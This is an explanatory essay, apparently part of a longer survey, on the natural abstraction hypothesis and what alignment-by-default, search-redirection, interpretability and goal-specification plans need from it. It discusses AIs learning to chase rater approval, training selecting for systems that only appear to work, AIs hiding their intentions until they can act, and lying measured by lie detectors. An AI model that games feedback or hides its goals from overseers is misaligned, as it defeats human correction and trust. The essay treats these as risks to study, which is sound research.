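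Suppose a learner has 1,000 concepts, one of which is "good for the user". It would have to build the concept "likely to win the rater's approval", so it initially treats approval as a thousand times less likely to explain the ratings. The two concepts agree in 99 cases out of 100, and the ratings actually follow approval, except that one in ten is wrong at random. The learner needs about eight ratings to pick "good for the user" out of the 1,000, since an unrelated concept disagrees with it half the time. After about 400 ratings, the rare cases where the user's good and the rater's approval differ have provided enough evidence to offset approval's lower starting probability, and the learner switches to approval. The window in which it favors "good for the user" therefore runs from about 8 ratings to about 400. If four ratings in ten are wrong, both ends increase by the same factor, to about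 170 and 8,500.

The head start exists only because the learner had no concept of approval. But people seek and predict approval all the time, so it may well be a natural abstraction too. If so, the ratings start to favour approval as soon as the two concepts differ, which leaves almost no head start. A stronger version of the hypothesis could therefore make the second step harder.

Wentworth gave the second step a 10 to 20 per cent chance if the first succeeded. Multiplying this by his estimate for the first step gives 7 to 14 per cent, and he put the chance of the whole path succeeding at about 10 per cent in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. He thought deception was the most likely cause of failure, because developers who keep whatever seems to work will select for systems that are good at appearing to work. He thought success would be especially valuable because an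 AI with the right goal could design its successor without passing on an error, though nobody could be sure that it had the right goal.

*The Plan − 2023 Version* repeats the estimate of roughly 10 per cent for alignment by default. By then, Wentworth expected the part about shared concepts to basically work, but thought that rewarding the AI and fixing problems as they appear would fail. He quoted Yudkowsky's argument that raters make systematic errors, so the concept that best predicts their ratings includes those errors. *Simulators Increase the Likelihood of Alignment by Default*, by another author, raises the estimate from 10 to around 30 per cent after ChatGPT and GPT-4, arguing that the first AI with general human-level abilities would probably be a language model.

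### The things people value

Wentworth's 70 per cent estimate covered less than many readers thought. He later explained that he was confident that the inputs to human values were natural, meaning the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people. He raised his estimate for these to at least 85 per cent. He was much less sure that the values themselves were natural, because they vary between cultures far more than the concept of a tree does.

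Having the inputs would still help a lot because, as a reviewer of the 2020 essay pointed out, a learner would need less data. If people's values were a weighted sum of 20 things for which an AI already had concepts, 20 accurate ratings of sufficiently different situations would determine the weights. A learner that knew only the positions of atoms would also have to discover the 20 things. Real values are more complicated than a weighted sum. The reviewer added that shared concepts can't eliminate the need for data, so bad data can still mislead the learner.

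The argument therefore takes two forms. If the AI has to learn human values without being taught them, human-compatibility must hold for values, which the middle version ("most human concepts") doesn't guarantee. If the AI needs to learn only the inputs to those values, the middle versions of human-compatibility and convergence are probably enough, but people have to teach it the rest. Abstractability alone supports neither form, because even if the world can be summarized compactly, the AI may use different summaries from ours.

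### Redirecting an AI's search

Under Wentworth's preferred plan, developers choose the AI's goal directly instead of leaving it to training. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, he proposes that researchers find the part of an AI that searches for plans, find the concept they want the AI to pursue, and connect the two. The AI would then have the goal its developers chose, although they would still have to choose well. He guessed that "what the user intends" would be easier to express in an AI's own concepts than "human values". A reader of *The Plan 2022 Update* (2022) also welcomed his move from ambitious value learning towards targets like corrigibility.

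For this plan, human-compatibility and convergence have to hold for the chosen goal. Discreteness matters too, because a near-variant that is harmless for prediction can be disastrous as a goal. Suppose researchers want an AI to make a gear turn as fast as possible, but the closest concept they can find inside it is

0.96 × speed + 0.28 × temperature.

On ordinary gears, where speed and temperature vary independently and by equal amounts, the AI's target has a correlation of 0.96 with speed. But suppose one unit of energy can raise either the speed by one unit or the temperature by ten. Using it on speed adds 0.96 to the target, while using it on heat adds 2.8, so the AI will heat the gear and never make it turn faster.

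Researchers also need a way to locate the concept. Wentworth thinks current methods are unreliable because they assume that concepts correspond to neurons or to directions in a network's activation space. When a neuron responds to several unrelated things, he takes that as a sign that researchers have chosen the wrong units. He hopes to eventually have a theorem that links structures inside a trained network to natural abstractions outside it.

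The most disputed requirement, which is separate from the three claims, is that the AI must contain a general search that someone can redirect. One commenter doubted this because an AI that can do 10¹⁵ calculations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. The commenter argued that it might compare ten or a million, but then most of the work would be coming up with those plans, and the methods for doing that may suit only the old goal. Another commenter pointed out that if a chess engine were told to collect pawns instead of winning, its tables of solved endgames would be useless. Wentworth replied that people redirect their own searches all the time. He gave the example of someone he knew who, over a couple of years, had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, ship books abroad by Christmas and moderate online debates.

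The argument continued in the comments on *The Plan − 2025 Update*. One critic imagined trying to edit a person so that they would prove a famous theorem, print the proof on every planet in the galaxy and then destroy all intelligent life in the galaxy. The critic expected this to be about as hard as writing a new mind from scratch, because a mind's values are spread messily through all of it. Another commenter replied that people can easily imagine having a different goal, and that they plan for it almost as well as for their own goals. The commenter argued that an edit that kept a person doing this would already redirect a lot of planning ability. After a few hours' thought, the critic became somewhat more hopeful about redirecting a mind towards well-defined research problems, but still considered human values a harder target.

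Wentworth himself doesn't think the plan is robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal.

### Findings that carry over between models

A researcher who has worked out how one AI model represents lying would like to find the same concept in the next model without starting again. Whether this is possible depends mainly on convergence. The weak version of convergence is enough if the models have similar designs and training, but the middle version is required if they are very different. Human-compatibility matters only for the concepts that people want to read.

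Models also have to store a concept in similar forms, which Wentworth and Lorell's theorem doesn't guarantee. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* claims only that the theorem's conditions establish an approximate match in at least some cases. Chan and colleagues agree that shared abstractions would make interpretability more likely to succeed, but think existing research is making progress without a theory of them.

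If convergence fails, researchers can repeat the work for each model. *Alignment will happen by default*, an essay from November 2025, describes an experiment in which Cundy and Gleave trained lie detectors on a model's internal numbers, then used them to reward honesty in further training. The rate of lying fell from 25 to 5 per cent. This required a usable concept of lying in one model, whether or not other models shared it. Convergence would save labour, which could matter if developers release new models faster than anyone can study them.

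### Goals about trees and people

Someone who plants a tree wants the tree to be healthy, and wouldn't be satisfied with only believing that it was. This wish is hard to turn into a goal for a machine because "tree" is a latent variable in the planter's model of the world, and a list of all the particles in the garden doesn't mark which ones belong to the tree. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem. *Convergence of abstractions*, a research group's short statement of its aims, makes the related point that an AI that optimises for our values probably needs sufficiently precise versions of the concepts those values depend on.

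This argument relies on abstractability more than the others do. If the tree has a small summary that stands out in the physics, a program could in principle find it without examining any learner's concepts. Human-compatibility must also hold for the things people value, so that the program finds the object the planter meant. Convergence matters only if the AI must also think in terms of the same objects. The middle versions are enough as long as the exceptions aren't things people care about.

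The goal also has to survive changes in the AI's theory of physics. If the goal refers to atoms and the AI later adopts a deeper theory in which atoms aren't basic, the goal may no longer refer to anything. Researchers call this an ontological crisis. A goal that refers to a natural summary should be safer, since you can learn the same things about a tree's roots from its leaves whatever atoms turn out to be.

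Chan and colleagues find this a plausible reason to study abstraction but doubt that a theory of it has to come first. They compare such a theory to measure theory, which mathematicians use to formalise probability, although people can do a lot of useful probability without it. People can also teach an AI what they mean by "friendship" through examples, as they teach one another. But if friendship has no small summary, nobody will have an independent description to check what the AI learned against.

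### The case from foreign concepts

*My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* describes what Wentworth thinks would happen if the hypothesis failed badly. People build goal-directed AIs vastly more powerful than we are, and human concepts can't be translated faithfully into the AIs' own. Nobody can then give these AIs human values, or instructions that they will follow as intended. An AI that wants to keep "humans" around may replace us with something that needs fewer resources and fits its own idea of a human. Interpretability provides only rough correlations. The AIs know that their goals will diverge from ours, so they have a reason to hide their intentions until they can act. In such a world, Wentworth considers a 99 per cent chance of doom reasonable.

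This argument requires human-compatibility or convergence to fail only for the concepts people would use to state the goal. Yudkowsky expects the largest differences in those concepts, human values and corrigibility. The argument works even if AIs converge with one another, because concepts shared only among AIs don't help us.

Translation can also fail even when it is possible. Suppose specifying a concept in the AI's terms takes 10 yes-or-no choices, and developers get each one right 99 per cent of the time. They will get the whole translation right about 90 per cent of the time. If it takes 1,000 choices and any mistake ruins the result, they will succeed about once in 23,000 attempts.

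A year and a half after Yudkowsky commented on the post, Wentworth wrote a fuller reply. He agreed that an AI wouldn't use "easy to understand" in its own thinking as people do. But he argued that if the AI had the concept for predicting people, developers could use that concept, as long as they didn't expect the AI to care about it. He also said that he first wants a powerful AI to work on hard science and engineering, which need few concepts of this kind. And he had begun to suspect that corrigibility is natural after all, because it resembles the way an agent should pursue a subgoal without wrecking the rest of the plan.

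If the hypothesis is true, the argument's premise about translation is false. But both men also doubt that training can reliably give an AI a chosen goal, even one that translates easily, so the argument's conclusion could still be right.

### A concept of goodness under pressure

A newer worry applies if some AIs already have a concept of goodness much like ours. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* discusses Claude Opus 3, an Anthropic model that led some people to believe that training can find a fairly general concept of good. If this concept is natural, handing control to such AIs looks safer, and people who retrain them might even pull them away from goodness towards narrower interests. If AIs arrive at it only under particular conditions, it may match ours in many cases but differ when the stakes are high. That would make it riskier to hand over control, to do more reinforcement learning,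 or to use iterated amplification, in which developers use copies of one AI to train a stronger one.

This worry requires the weak version of convergence on goodness to be true and the strong version to be false. It depends on the difference between an AI agreeing with people on average and agreeing with them about every outcome, which *The Plan − 2023 Version* explains with a simple bound. Suppose people score every possible outcome from 0 to 100, and the AI's scores never differ from theirs by more than 2 points. The AI may overrate its favourite outcome by 2 points and underrate the best available one by 2, so its favourite can be at most 4 points worse than the best, and errors that are small for every outcome do little harm.

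Even rare errors can be disastrous. Suppose one outcome in a million is worthless, but the AI gives it the top score. If the AI considers 1,000 outcomes at random, it has about a 0.1 per cent chance of finding such an outcome. If it considers 10 million, it will almost certainly find one and choose it.

Even strong convergence means only that learners use approximately the same summaries, and in the theorem about natural latents the approximation error is an average. If an AI's concept settles a yes-or-no question in 99 per cent of cases and leaves it at 50/50 in the rest, the average uncertainty is only 0.01 bits, but a powerful optimiser could still seek out the unsettled 1 per cent.

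Wentworth is hopeful because some concepts have definitions that withstand any amount of optimisation, although nobody has a comparable definition of goodness. His example is an engineer who wants to stop a device from leaking secrets by radio. If the engineer requires zero mutual information between the signal and the secret, no attacker can learn anything about the secret from the signal. Requiring zero correlation is not enough, because uncorrelated signals can still leak information. If the secret is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 and the signal is its square, the correlation is zero, but the signal still reveals whether the secret is 0, which is 0.92 bits of information.

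Readers of *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* disagreed about how widely other minds would share our idea of goodness. One argued that human moral instincts are adaptations for social primates that cooperate in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals, so human cultures would share the idea but intelligent insects that lived in colonies might not. Another replied that instincts and concepts are separate, since people have the concepts of complete egoism and complete altruism but are neither complete egoists nor complete altruists.

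### Knowing and caring

All three claims are about the concepts that learners use to model the world, and none is about what learners want. An AI could therefore understand human values without sharing them, just as a poisoner needs an accurate concept of health to do harm. The 2013 essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care* made this objection. A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* thought it had become less persuasive, because today's AIs seem to learn their representations before they receive further training.

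That order does help, since trainers can reward behaviour that depends on a concept the AI already has. In the earlier calculation, about eight ratings were enough to pick one concept out of 1,000, but it is just as easy to pick out the wrong one. A commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* argued more generally that an AI with a mind like ours would be more likely to contain our value concepts, but that pointing the AI at them would be no easier. *Convergence of abstractions* also calls pointing an optimiser at an accurate representation of human values "far from a sufficient plan".

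Some recent optimism relies on how AIs behave and makes no claim about how their concepts arise. *Alignment will happen by default* reports that once a model knows it isn't supposed to do insider trading, it doesn't. Some researchers have become much less worried. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026). The same article argues that some of the biggest problems are far from solved. Good behaviour is evidence, but mostly about the kinds of situation in which someone has tested it, and people who worry that AIs may not share our concept of goodness also expect agreement in those situations.

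### Plans that need little agreement

If only the weak versions of the three claims were true, developers could still train AIs to use human concepts. Chan and colleagues suggest putting more effort into this if AIs don't share our concepts by default. Such training worked to some extent for the vision models trained on what people had highlighted in pictures. But an AI that could predict better with other concepts would be under pressure to drop ours, so the training would have to keep rewarding the use of human concepts. Developers could also try to build an AI whose mind works like a human one, which would produce shared concepts even if learners agree only because they are similar.

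Other plans can start with less agreement between human and AI concepts. In a proposal called debate, two AIs argue before a human judge. A commenter on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* noted that debate can use poor interpretability tools. Even if the debaters could show only which neurons were active, one could warn the judge that the other was thinking about making a pathogen. That warning requires one recognisable concept, whereas redirecting the search requires an accurate version of the whole goal.

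A commenter on Wentworth's post about Yudkowsky suggested that many AIs with different and changing abilities might agree to respect one another's rights. The AIs would need a common idea of who has rights and what violates them, but they wouldn't have to understand what people value. People would be safe only if that idea included them among those with rights.

The table lists what each argument or plan requires. "Weak", "middle" and "strong" refer to the same versions of the claims as before.

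| Argument or plan | Abstractability | Human-compatibility | Convergence | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment by default, if the AI finds human values ready-made | Weak | Must hold for values themselves | Middle, with people included | Feedback that picks out values and not approval |
| Alignment by default, if the AI finds only the things people value | Weak | Middle | Middle, with people included | Good data on how people weigh those things |
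| Redirecting an AI's search | Weak | Must hold for the chosen goal | Middle, with people included | Discreteness, a way to locate the concept, and a general search inside the AI |
| Carrying interpretability findings over to new models | Not needed | Only for concepts people want to read | Weak for similar models, middle for very different ones | Similar internal forms |
| Specifying goals about trees and people | Middle | Middle | Only if the AI must think about the same objects | A way to compute the summaries |
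| Disaster from foreign concepts | Not needed | May hold or fail | Fails between people and AIs for values and corrigibility, but may hold among AIs | Very powerful AIs that pursue goals |
| Goodness that comes apart under pressure | Not needed | Not needed | Weak version holds for goodness, strong version fails | Strong optimisation |
| Optimism based on behaviour | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Good behaviour that continues in new situations |
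| Training AIs to use human concepts | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Training that keeps the AI from replacing them |
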